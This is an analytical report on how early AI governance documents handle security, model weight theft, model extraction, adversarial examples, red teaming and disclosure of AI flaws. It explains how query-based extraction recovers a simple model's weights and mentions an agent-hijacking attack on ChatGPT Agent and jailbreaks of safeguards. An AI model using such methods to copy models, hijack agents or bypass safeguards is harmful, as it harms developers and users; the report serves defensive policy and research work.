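# Security and theft recommendations in AI governance reports, 2018 to 2020

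## What were these reports, and what could be stolen from an AI developer?

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe, who directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the field was still "in its infancy". Three documents published between February 2018 and April 2020 gave the field much of its early agenda. One covers malicious uses of AI, one sets out research questions, and one proposes ways for AI developers to show that they keep their promises.

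Security comes up in all three reports, but the theft of trained models comes up much less, though it is now a leading security concern. A trained model is an AI system that has finished learning and is stored as files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model if they have suitable code and hardware.

### Three documents and one circle of authors

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is about how to forecast, prevent and mitigate the harm people could deliberately do with AI. It was published in February 2018. According to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), an article for the Future of Life Institute, the report had 100 pages and 26 authors from 14 institutions. The institute, a nonprofit, had paid for part of the work. Miles Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's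 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, an AI company; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group; the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank; and Endgame, a security firm.

The report limits its subject on page 10 to technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or looked plausible within five years. It covers only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. This excludes accidents and races between developers who cut corners on safety. A thief who copies a model and then only competes with its owner is at best a borderline case under this definition.

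Six months later, Dafoe (2018) published *AI Governance*, a research agenda of just over 50 pages. The first draft dates from July 2017 and version 1.0 from 27 August 2018. Dafoe wrote it to orient newcomers to the field and emphasized extreme risks, such as great-power war and AI systems that do not share human values. It consists mostly of questions, and he declined on principle to say which ones readers should work on first. He tried to cover every question that could prove pivotal, but warned that the agenda was not close to comprehensive.

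The third document, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), addressed a different worry. Many AI companies had published ethics principles by 2020, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies followed them. The report looked for ways to support what it called verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and that people can test against evidence. It proposed ten mechanisms, grouped under institutions, software and hardware. The report runs to 80 pages and has 59 authors with 30 affiliations, among them OpenAI, Google, Intel and several universities. In its own summary of the report, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

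The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 on trust in AI development generally. According to Appendix I, specialists then drafted the subsections on mechanisms they knew, and the lead authors narrowed the subject after outside reviewers commented, partly to "stay in our lane". So a topic with no specialist in the group probably had little chance of getting a section.

Ten of the 26 authors from 2018 are also listed on the 2020 report. Brundage and Avin led both, and the other eight are Jack Clark of OpenAI, Helen Toner, Peter Eckersley, Dafoe, Paul Scharre, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Haydn Belfield and Carrick Flynn. Dafoe is the only named author of his agenda, but he thanks seven of his 2018 co-authors on its first page, including Brundage, Toner and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. People also moved between the institutions involved. By 2020, Brundage had gone from Oxford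 to OpenAI, and Toner had gone from Open Philanthropy, which funded Dafoe's centre, to a think tank at Georgetown University.

So the three documents are not independent sources. Where they agree, or all omit a subject, the reason may be the habits of one circle of people. The 2020 report is a partial exception because 49 of its authors were new. But according to its opening footnote, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with everything in the text, except for the lead authors.

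### The Oxford workshop of February 2017

The 2018 report grew out of a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. According to the organisers' notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The topics included automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the politics of who owns and regulates advanced AI. Theft from an AI developer was not among the topics listed, though the list was not a full programme.

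Appendix A of the 2018 report lists 36 participants. Two were longtime computer security specialists, Ross Anderson of Cambridge and Ben Laurie of DeepMind. The meeting ran under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On the first morning, experts gave background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, emphasising risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon, participants discussed attack scenarios and then defences in groups.

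A smaller group returned on the second day. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable, so the writers would know what to focus on. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants and to other experts.

The vote matters for anyone who wants to know why some ideas got pages and others a line. Unfortunately Appendix A contains no tally and no list of the options, so a reader cannot tell which proposals lost and which nobody put forward. Scattered remarks elsewhere in the report fill in a little:

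- Some participants considered the concentration of power in a few organisations the biggest threat from AI (p. 90). The authors set this aside as a systemic problem outside their scope.
- Participants worried that technical researchers would avoid the whole subject of malicious use, for fear of tarnishing their field and losing funding (p. 51).
- Participants explored security features for AI chips, and the authors' example is a chip that would stop people from copying a trained model off it (p. 85).

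The last item shows at least that someone had already thought of guarding a model against copying.

### What a developer holds, and three ways to get it

An AI developer has ideas about how to build systems, code that implements them, data for the systems to learn from, and computing power to do the learning. The learning produces weights, which are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how the finished model responds to an input. All of these can be stolen, but in different ways. Employees can take ideas with them when they leave, someone can copy code and data as files, and an intruder can use a company's computers without taking anything.

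Dafoe named computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the plausible key inputs to AI progress (p. 22). Weights are not on the list because they are produced from these inputs. He also pointed out that training a system can take far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained one system could then run thousands of copies of it (p. 17). He was writing about how fast AI might spread, but the same imbalance makes weights attractive to a thief, who can run the system without the computing power needed to train it.

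A company might train an image classifier and offer it online. A customer uploads a photograph and receives a label with a confidence score, such as "cat, 0.93". In 2018 Brundage and colleagues gave image recognition as an example of a service that companies already sold in this way, with the model staying on the provider's own machines. The classifier can be written as a function y = f(x; w), where x is the photograph, y the answer and w the weights. With 25 million weights of four bytes each, w fills a 100-megabyte file, which fits easily on a memory stick.

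A rival who wants this classifier has three routes.

**Weight theft** means copying w itself. The rival might hack the server, bribe an employee or walk out with a disk. Given the code for f, which may well be public, he now has exactly the same classifier. He can alter it and run it where the company cannot see him.

In **model extraction**, the rival imitates the model without taking the file. He opens an account like any other customer, submits photographs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and records each answer yᵢ. He then looks for weights w′ such that f(xᵢ; w′) is close to yᵢ for every photograph he submitted. Page 26 of the 2018 report describes this as a way to infer the parameters of a remote system from its inputs and outputs.

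How well it works depends on the model. Suppose the service used logistic regression, a simple method that multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

where x₁ to x_d are now the d numbers in a single input. Each query yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. If the service returns exact probabilities, d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for every weight. A deep neural network offers no such tidy algebra, and the rival will usually have to settle for an imitation that agrees with the original most of the time. The 2018 authors left the effectiveness of extraction in different settings as an open question (p. 91).

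**Replication** involves no contact with the company. The rival reads the published research, collects his own photographs, rents computers and trains a classifier from scratch. The new classifier's weights will differ from w, but it may do the job equally well. He needs skill, data and money, and the company can't stop him by securing its servers.

A rival who only wants a good classifier will choose whichever is easiest: stealing the weight file, extracting the model or replicating it. Strong security on the weight file therefore adds, at most, the time and expense of extraction or replication. It delays the rival by about three weeks if a competent team can rebuild the classifier in that time, but it is much more valuable if rebuilding takes a year and a very large budget.

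In 2018, rebuilding an AI system was often quick because researchers published by default. Brundage and colleagues observed that others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks (p. 17), and that papers shared anything from a rough outline of a system to its full source code (p. 54). Researchers who held something back usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance so that nobody would beat them to a later result. A group might release its code but leave out the settings that made it work well, and each omission raised the skill and computing power that an imitator needed. The most open groups also released the trained model, with tutorials (pp. 87–88), which left nothing to steal. In 2019, OpenAI broke with this custom by holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

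Even after publication, some people could replicate work more easily than others. Powerful computers could be costly to obtain even where software and scientific findings were easy to get, according to the 2018 report (p. 17). Replication was cheap for those who had the computers or whose project needed few of them.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

People who call for better AI security may mean different things. They may want to defend society against attacks that AI makes easier, such as fraudulent emails that software tailors to each victim. They may want to defend AI systems against manipulation. One example in the 2018 report is a stop sign with a few altered pixels, which a person still reads correctly but a self-driving car may not (p. 20). Or they may want to protect the developer's own assets, including the weights, from theft.

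Brundage and colleagues' 2018 summary of the prospects for defence covers securing AI systems themselves and securing people and systems from AI-enabled attacks (pp. 61–62). These are two of the three meanings. The summary does not separately cover the third, protecting the developer's assets, although they note on page 53 that a successful attack on an AI system can give the attacker access to the trained model.

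Loose wording makes the meanings easy to confuse. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned "how to design software and hardware to make it less hackable" among the 2018 report's suggestions. A less hackable system might resist manipulation, theft, or both. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues gave the example of developers claiming that the cloud services running their AI systems are secure, which is ambiguous in the same way.

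Such proposals can be sorted by what goes wrong if the defence fails. Some defences protect society, for example from automated fraud that takes money from members of the public. Others protect the AI system, for example from manipulation that makes a car misread a sign. A third group protects the developer's assets, for example by preventing a rival from obtaining a classifier. In the older terms of computer security, manipulation damages a system's integrity and theft damages its confidentiality.

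One harm can lead to another. Someone who steals a model may use it to attack the public, and someone who has the weights can calculate which altered pixels will fool the classifier instead of guessing from outside. Model extraction is harder to categorize because the attacker sends carefully chosen inputs to a live system, much as a manipulator would. But it belongs with theft, because the classifier keeps giving customers correct answers while the company loses exclusive possession of the model.

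## What did the 2018 Malicious Use report say about theft?

Very little of the 2018 report is about theft. The obvious search terms appear 16 times in about 100 pages, excluding the reference list.

| Word | Uses | Subject and page |
|---|---|---|
| theft | 2 | facial recognition datasets (p. 53); personal data (p. 65) |
| steal | 0 | |
| stolen | 1 | hardware (p. 86) |
| espionage | 1 | obtaining AI code (p. 59) |
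| extraction | 4 | model extraction (pp. 26, 84, 90, 91) |
| copy, copies, copying | 6 | preventing copies of AI systems (p. 54, twice on p. 85); other matters (pp. 16, 44, 96) |
| insider, insiders | 2 | misuse by people inside AI providers (p. 90); an unrelated sense (p. 94) |

Ten of the 16 concern someone taking an AI system or the data behind it. Six of those ten are in Appendix B, a list of questions for further research. The word "weights" does not appear.

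A word search misses some relevant passages, though. For example, Brundage and colleagues discussed compromised systems and tempting targets on pages 36 and 42 without using any of the search terms.

### Break-ins

On page 42, in a discussion of attacks with drones and other robots, the report gives its clearest account of why someone might want another organisation's trained model. Much of the software for such attacks, including tools for face detection and navigation, was already free to download. But some powerful tools were harder to get, such as large trained classification systems. These were expensive to train and hosted in big companies' clouds, where they "may be tempting for malicious actors to build from".

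Brundage and colleagues found it encouraging that if a few companies hold the best systems, those companies can control who uses them. They pointed readers to their later discussion of central access licensing, in which customers use a model on the provider's servers without receiving a copy. They didn't add here that the companies also need to keep intruders out, though that follows from the same reasoning.

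The Malicious Use report comes closer to discussing theft on page 36, where it says that centralisation often helps defenders but "raises the stakes if central systems are compromised". Google's spam filter, for example, protects each user better because it learns from a very large number of them. The report doesn't specify what would be at stake. Since the surrounding text is about spam filters and network monitoring, a filter that lets attacks through is probably a better guess than a filter that someone copies. The report's worst case on page 20 is similar. An attacker takes over a server that directs autonomous weapons, and the weapons fire on civilians or their own side.

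The most direct statement about theft is on page 53, where the authors give three reasons why AI matters to cybersecurity. The second is that a successful attack on an AI-based system can give the attacker "the algorithms and/or trained models used by the system", so they recognised weight theft as a possible result of a break-in. Their two examples are less clear. One is the theft of the datasets that social networks use for facial recognition, which is a loss of data rather than weights. The other is "the compromise of an algorithm" for analysing satellite imagery, which could mean that an intruder copies the algorithm or tampers with it so that it fails to detect something.

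The Malicious Use report concludes from all three reasons that cybersecurity must be a major and continuing priority in preventing harm from AI systems, and that AI developers must adopt its best practices wherever they apply. A developer who followed this would presumably protect its trained models from theft too, but would have to infer that step because the recommendation is so general.

The report's fictional scenarios suggest what its authors expected attackers to do. In one (pp. 24–25), Jackie manages a security robot through an administrator's console. She opens a brochure for model trains, which an AI system chose to suit her interests, and it infects her computer. The malware sends her username and password to a criminal server, where someone will soon buy them. The buyer will have full access to the robot and could perhaps copy its software, including any trained model stored on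 it, but in the story he'll use the access to subvert the robot.

Attackers in the other stories don't need to steal any AI. Criminal gangs adopt a new method of finding software flaws a year or two after large companies do (p. 25). An assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot bought with cash at an office supply store (p. 27).

A note on page 52 warns that attackers may take over poorly secured systems and use the systems' computing power and data for more capable attacks, which would then seem to come from the victims. The attackers would be stealing inputs to AI from ordinary members of the public.

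On page 65, The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence considered future systems that are highly capable and take little expertise to operate. Malicious people might give such a system dangerous goals by hacking it or by building their own. Weight theft would be a third route, and in one respect worse than hacking, because the owner may be able to shut down a hacked system but not a copy running on the thief's machines.

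### Queries and insiders

Model extraction first appears on page 26, as the last item in a list of digital attacks, where it gets a title and one sentence. The Malicious Use report does not say who would extract a model or what they would do with it.

Appendix B also suggests tools that automatically detect extraction attempts (p. 84), and it acknowledges that extraction may let bad actors get around central access licensing, one of the report's own proposals (p. 90). The report doesn't give comparable treatment to break-ins at AI developers, even though a successful break-in yields the exact model.

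The Malicious Use report also discussed queries that reveal the training data (pp. 91, 95). In a model inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs data from a model's answers. In a membership inference attack, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, such as a certain patient's record in a hospital's dataset. The report treated both as threats to the privacy of the people in the data. Protecting against them usually reduces performance somewhat, so the report raised the concern that developers might have too little incentive to do it (p. 96).

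The one-line scenario has since become a diplomatic issue. In September 2026 the NSA, a US intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in accusing China-based AI companies of industrial-scale distillation of American companies' models, which means training new models on the outputs of existing ones. Their advisory called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The White House had made a similar accusation in April. The official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release seemingly comparable models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

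The Malicious Use report mentions insiders once, on page 90. It says that if a few organisations provide most AI services, people inside them have more opportunity for malicious use, with or without their employer's approval. The passage is about employees who misuse the service, not those who copy the model and leave. Central access makes that kind of theft a bigger problem too, because the provider holds a model that outsiders can't simply download.

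### The espionage argument

The report's only mention of espionage is on page 59, in a discussion of whether attackers will be able to get hold of powerful AI. The argument has four steps:

1. If cutting-edge research stays as open as it was in 2018, attackers will be able to do significantly more harm with digital and robotic systems within five years.
2. Developers and regulators will increasingly see that AI is dual-use, meaning that people can put it to good or bad ends, and will impose more limits on access.
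3. Limits on the spread of code are unlikely to work fully on their own. Some people won't comply, and "sufficiently motivated and well resourced actors can use espionage to obtain such code".
4. Other measures can probably still reduce the risk from less capable actors. These are more secure systems, responsible disclosure of developments that could be misused, and greater awareness among policymakers.

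Brundage and colleagues gave no source or example for the claim about espionage, but it is plausible. They knew what skilled hackers had done elsewhere, and mentioned the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the hacking of the Clinton and Macron election campaigns.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, mainly because it is such a narrow claim. It concerns people who rely *solely* on limiting access to code and expect this to succeed *fully*. A policy that doesn't fully succeed can still keep the code away from nearly everyone.

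The weakness of this argument is that the Malicious Use report assumes espionage will succeed, when that depends on how well the target defends itself. A competent criminal gang may be able to steal code kept on an ordinary office network, while perhaps only a handful of intelligence services can steal it from isolated machines that few employees can reach. The threat of espionage is therefore at least as good a reason to guard the code as to doubt the value of withholding it. The two measures also depend on each other, because withholding code keeps it only from people who can't steal it.

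Most of this counterargument follows from Step 4, where the Malicious Use report accepts that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only the less capable attackers. The same reasoning applies to a developer's own servers. The phrase "making systems more secure" may include those servers, since it doesn't specify which systems. But the sentence is about people who use AI to do harm, so the phrase more likely refers to the systems they would attack.

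There are two things to be said in the authors' defence. The first is that files are easy to copy. A developer that keeps out 19 thieves has gained little if the twentieth puts the code online. Suppose 20 groups try to steal it and each has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If better security cuts each group's chance to 1%, the total chance falls to about 18%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the attempts wouldn't be independent because every group faces the same defences. Still, moderate security may not be enough against many determined thieves, while very good security can make a large difference. It also matters who succeeds, because an intelligence service may well prefer to keep what it has stolen to itself.

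The second is that guarding code does nothing about imperfect compliance, the other half of step 3. If one laboratory secures an algorithm and another publishes an equivalent, attackers can use the published one. This was probably the bigger problem in 2018, when replication was often quick. The Malicious Use report may therefore have been right not to expect much from better security for ordinary research code.

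That defence works less well for expensive trained models. A published paper can explain how to build a system, but the reader still has to pay for the training. The Malicious Use report noted on page 42 that some trained systems were costly and tempting, and on page 59 that capable actors could steal what they wanted. Together, these points make a case for protecting weights, but the report never connected them, and its passage on espionage is only about code.

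### Which thefts fall within the report's scope

Brundage and colleagues limited their report to deliberate attacks on someone's security using technology plausible within five years. They left out races between developers and indirect threats such as mass unemployment (pp. 10–11).

They didn't apply these rules to theft themselves. The following table is one way to do so:

| Case | Within scope? | Reason |
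|---|---|---|
| A criminal copies a company's voice-imitation model to defraud people | Yes | He compromises an AI developer and then deploys AI against victims |
| A hacker uses AI tools to steal a bank's customer data | Yes | He deploys AI to undermine others' security |
| A hostile state copies a model to plan attacks on its neighbour | Yes | The aim is to undermine another country's security |
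| A rival firm extracts a classifier and sells a cheaper version | Borderline | The aim is commercial, though the owner loses a secret |
| An employee leaks a model because he believes in open research | Probably not | He has no hostile aim, though later users of the model may |
| Two developers cut corners on safety after one steals from the other | Partly | The theft may count, but the race that follows doesn't |
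| A thief copies a system that outperforms people at every task | No | The authors put such systems outside their main scope (p. 16) |

Whether a rival's theft of a company's secrets counts as malicious use depends on the definition. A note on page 9 defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and the company could argue that this covers the theft. Under the stricter wording on page 10, the rival would have to aim to undermine the company's security, and it may only want the company's customers. Much of the distillation that American officials complained about in 2026 would be borderline for the same reason.

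The report's five-year limit excludes less than one might expect, because it ran until early 2023 and the expensive classifiers on page 42 already existed when the report was written. Leaving out race dynamics does exclude an important worry, that theft lets a less careful developer catch up with a more careful one and puts pressure on both to hurry.

But the first and third cases in the table fit comfortably. They also fit one of the report's stated aims, to propose ways to "prevent malicious actors from accessing and deploying dangerous AI capabilities" (p. 11), because stealing a model is an obvious way to access its capabilities.

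### No recommendation to guard the model

The report makes four high-level recommendations (pp. 51–52). Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. The field should adopt best practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

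Only the third recommendation comes close to addressing the protection of trained models. Its example is red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's systems and practices to find weaknesses. A developer that did this thoroughly might well discover that outsiders could access its model weights. But the recommendation doesn't list this as a purpose of red teaming, and its stated concern is dual-use research.

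The four priority areas for further research (pp. 53–57) are more detailed:

- **Learning from cybersecurity.** This is the closest match. It includes the warning about access to trained models, and it asks whether hardware could prevent copying. That is a question about what future chips might do, and it leaves open what a developer should do with the computers it already has.
- **Openness.** The proposals here concern what developers choose to publish or share. They offer no protection against someone who takes what the developer has withheld.
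- **A culture of responsibility.** The authors proposed education, ethical standards, whistleblowing measures and better narratives about AI. Theft doesn't come up.
- **Technological and policy solutions.** The authors asked whether anyone could monitor the inputs to AI, namely hardware, talent, code and data. Trained models are outputs, and aren't on the list. The authors also asked whether lawmakers should adjust legal definitions of hacking to cover manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, but didn't ask the same about model extraction.

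Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, summarised it in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). They worked at OpenAI, which trained its own models, so they had more reason than most to worry about theft. They recommended red teaming, confidential reporting of flaws and selective sharing of sensitive research with trusted organisations, but didn't mention the theft of models. Even their account of the cleaning robot, which they described as hacked, is about someone using the robot against a victim.

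Brundage and colleagues asked for "effective information security" once, in their proposal for selective sharing (p. 55), and only from organisations that wanted to receive sensitive research. Appendix B adds that recipients might have to show established security routines or agree to random inspections (p. 91). They proposed no such requirement for the developer that produced the research and already had the model on its servers.

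## Which computer security practices did the 2018 report want AI to borrow?

The 2018 report's third recommendation was that the field of AI should adopt best practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems. Computer security was the main example, but Brundage and colleagues also pointed to biology, chemistry and nuclear technology. They didn't want to borrow everything, and cited governments' attempts to restrict cryptography through export controls as an example of poor regulation. AI resembles cryptography in that it runs on general-purpose computers and has many legitimate uses, so governments might try the same controls again. Brundage and colleagues thought this "may well be a path we should avoid" (p. 79).

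The details are in Priority Area 1 (pp. 53–54), on learning from the cybersecurity community. The report gave two reasons why AI made security more important, besides the danger that attackers could get hold of trained models. As computers control more machinery, hackers can do more physical damage. Hackers had already stopped a Jeep on a busy highway, and later learned to control its steering. AI may also make sophisticated attacks cheap enough to use on people who weren't worth attacking before.

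The authors listed six practices to research further and, where appropriate, adopt. They proposed a seventh, bounties, only in Appendix B. Red teaming is the only practice they urged outright. They explained on page 50 that they mainly wanted to draw attention to ideas and were wary of making specific proposals that might not be viable.

| Practice | What it mainly protects | Strength of the advice |
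|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | AI system; society | Firm: developers should make it a priority (p. 53) |
| Formal verification | AI system | Open question; workshop participants had doubts (pp. 53, 81) |
| Responsible disclosure | AI system | Open question (pp. 53, 83), though "vital" on p. 60 |
| Bounties | AI system | Open question (p. 84) |
| Security testing tools | AI system; developer's assets in one example of four | Open question (pp. 54, 84) |
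| Forecasting | Society | Open question (pp. 53–54) |
| Secure hardware | Developer's assets; AI system | Open question (pp. 54, 85–86) |

The developer's assets appear in only two rows. One covers secure hardware, which Brundage and colleagues believed nobody had yet developed specifically for AI. The other includes one suggested tool for detecting model extraction. None of the seven rows covers ordinary ways to guard a file, such as encrypting it, limiting which employees can open it, or logging who does. They may have considered such measures too obvious to list, since the table was of research topics and these measures required no research. Still, a developer could have adopted everything in the table except secure hardware and left its weights poorly guarded, unless its red team happened to check.

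### Red teaming

In computer security, a red team attacks its own organisation or a client, within limits that prevent lasting damage. It might send staff a fake email to obtain a password, use the password to enter the network, and see how far it gets. Sometimes a "blue team" tries to detect and stop the attack. The exercise helps the organisation find weaknesses in its defences before a real attacker does.

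Participants in the Oxford workshop considered red teaming clearly valuable for AI (p. 52). Brundage and colleagues advised developers to use it extensively, especially on critical systems, and to look for safety problems as well as security flaws.

Appendix B names two areas that seemed suited to such exercises (p. 80). One is AI-assisted hacking. Many of the attacks that worried Brundage and colleagues were still hypothetical, and an exercise would show how much skill they required and how well they worked. The model was the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which DARPA, the US military research agency, had teams write programs that attacked each other and defended themselves without human help. The winning program did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues wanted exercises that covered more kinds of attack, including attacks that trick people.

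The other area is adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and data that make AI systems go wrong. Researchers had written many theoretical papers about it, but systematic testing of systems in real use had barely started. The report described two early steps: CleverHans, a free software library for testing models against known attacks, and a 2017 competition between attackers and defenders of machine learning models.

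Studying what AI can hack or what can fool a classifier is narrower than red teaming in computer security, which would also cover the place where a developer stores its models. A team doing either kind of study has no particular reason to try to copy the weights.

This advice was firm, but it left several questions open (pp. 80–81). Can a red team find most of the serious flaws, or are there too many ways to attack? Who should run the exercises, and what would motivate them to do it? How can organisations share the lessons without teaching attackers? Perhaps the most useful question is how much skill it takes to undermine an AI system. A developer has few potential attackers to worry about if it takes the same expertise as building one, but there could be a great many if it takes only a downloaded program.

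### What is the patch for a fooled classifier?

A "0-day" is a security flaw that isn't publicly known, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare for it. Under responsible disclosure, the person who finds one tells the affected company privately. The two agree on a period for the company to write a patch, and the finder waits until that period ends to publish. These arrangements often protect the finder from legal action (p. 87).

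Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI should have its own disclosure procedures (p. 53). Elsewhere they sounded more certain, listing disclosure among the measures that would be vital once attackers and defenders both used AI widely (p. 60). They also called it low-hanging fruit for machine learning in critical systems (pp. 61–62), but the problems they raised in Appendix B make it look considerably harder.

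Suppose a photo program sets aside memory for a caption of 1,000 characters. A researcher finds that a caption of 5,000 characters spills into other memory and lets an attacker take over the computer. She tells the company, which has, say, 90 days to respond. A programmer adds a line of code that rejects captions over 1,000 characters, and the company sends out the fix as an update. Anyone who installs it is safe from this attack, whatever the attacker writes in the caption.

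Now suppose she finds a sticker that makes a car's image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. There is no faulty line to correct, because the mistake arises from millions of weights acting together. The manufacturer has several options:

- It can teach the classifier to recognise that particular sticker, but the attacker can then change the colour or move it slightly.
- It can retrain the classifier on many altered images with the correct labels, which is called adversarial training. This makes the next attack harder to find, but there may still be one.
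- It can clean up each image before the classifier sees it, which may fail against an attacker who knows about the cleaning.
- It can have the car check a map that shows where the stop signs are. The classifier is as easy to fool as before, but the car stops anyway.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, faced this problem in March 2020. It published a notice about misclassification in neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, and treated the flaw as part of the algorithm. Its staff knew of no specific practical solution. They recommended ordinary layers of protection around the system and adversarial training, the only well-tested defence, but warned that adversarial training makes attacks significantly harder and doesn't guarantee safety. In the cases they knew of, an attack took between seconds and weeks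 of ordinary computing time. They notified no vendors because the notice didn't concern any particular product.

The 2018 report raises the question of whom to notify about a flaw, and suggests the developers of the algorithm or the companies that use it (p. 83). If nearly every neural network has the flaw, there would be a great many companies to notify. The report also raises the question of how much notice to give before making the flaw public. Ninety days is reasonable if the company can finish a repair in that time, but if nobody knows how to repair the flaw, waiting mostly delays when customers find out.

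The 2018 report even asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private disclosure unnecessary. Private disclosure does seem unnecessary for the general fact that stickers can fool classifiers, which researchers already knew. But if a particular sticker works on cars now on the road, private notice gives the manufacturer time to add the map check or switch off a feature, even if it can't repair the classifier.

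The 2018 report also discussed how to weigh accuracy against robustness and computing requirements when choosing a defence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much accuracy can fall as robustness increases. It describes networks trained to tolerate small changes to images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 in 255 brightness levels, labelled 83.5% of unaltered photographs correctly. Another of the same basic design, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, labelled 57.2% correctly. A manufacturer that "patched" its classifier this way might produce a car that misreads more ordinary signs.

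In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) explored the mismatch through a thought experiment about what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers that the security industry uses to track known software flaws. Three of the researchers had also helped write the CERT/CC notice.

### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

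Some flaws in AI products have been easy to patch. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's testing body CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. This case is closer to the caption example than to the sticker example, because part of the attack relied on conventional software flaws.

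Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards against misuse, fall in between. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers consistently find more, so a patch may not protect the model for long. Their main complaint was that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. The two argued that AI needs the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago.

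*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors, supports much of that complaint. It found that only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to recognise them, while many companies that sell applications had generic policies that didn't address AI security. Vendors tended to update their policies only after academic papers and real incidents had exposed the problems. More than seven years after Brundage and colleagues asked whether the norm would extend to AI, many companies still had not adopted it.

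Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute started from the centre's toolkit for software flaws and suggested principles for programmes that collect reports of safeguard bypasses, with or without payment, Professional Security reported. This is what Recommendation 3 called for. Such programmes do little about weight theft, though, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards instead of bypassing them.

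### Bounties, testing tools and forecasts

Responsible disclosure relies on goodwill, and bounties add a financial incentive. Brundage and colleagues asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI and whether vendors should offer them for AI-specific exploits (p. 84). They also asked whether a government or charity could pay bounties when no vendor would, for instance when the flaws are in free machine learning software.

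The 2018 report didn't discuss which flaws should qualify for a bounty, which is difficult to decide for classifiers. If anyone with free software can produce a misleading image in seconds, a company can't sensibly pay for each one. It would have to reserve bounties for new methods of attack or for failures that matter in practice. A safeguard bypass is easier to define, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched bounty programmes that could help with such bypasses.

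Software companies also look for flaws automatically, for example by "fuzzing", in which a tool feeds a program many variations of its inputs to see what breaks. Brundage and colleagues asked what similar tools, if any, would make security testing routine for AI. Their examples were tools that generate adversarial data, analyse classification errors, suggest ways to make a model more robust, and detect attempts to extract a model or scan it remotely for vulnerabilities. Tools that generate adversarial data soon became easy to find. In its 2020 notice, CERT/CC told developers to test their models against known attacks and named three free libraries for doing so, including CleverHans.

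An extraction detector could look for customers who send unusual queries. Someone copying an image classifier may send images spread across everything it can recognise, rather than just the kind an ordinary customer wants labelled, such as holiday photographs. But there may be little time to detect the copying, because an attacker can recover the weights of a simple model, such as a logistic regression, with very few queries. A patient attacker could also divide the queries among several accounts.

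Forecasting is the least developed proposal on the list. It has no entry in Appendix B, and the executive summary omits it from the practices to borrow. The report asked whether "white-hat" researchers, who study attacks to help defenders, could predict how AI would make cyberattacks more effective. It also suggested that better tracking of AI progress might give defenders more time to prepare.

Other parts of the 2018 report suggest how this could work. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built an automated system that wrote phishing tweets to suit each target's interests, and many people clicked on the links (p. 33). Other researchers had trained a program to alter malware until antivirus software missed it (p. 34). Brundage and colleagues expected criminals and governments to make similar efforts, so these white-hat researchers had in effect forecast attacks by building them first.

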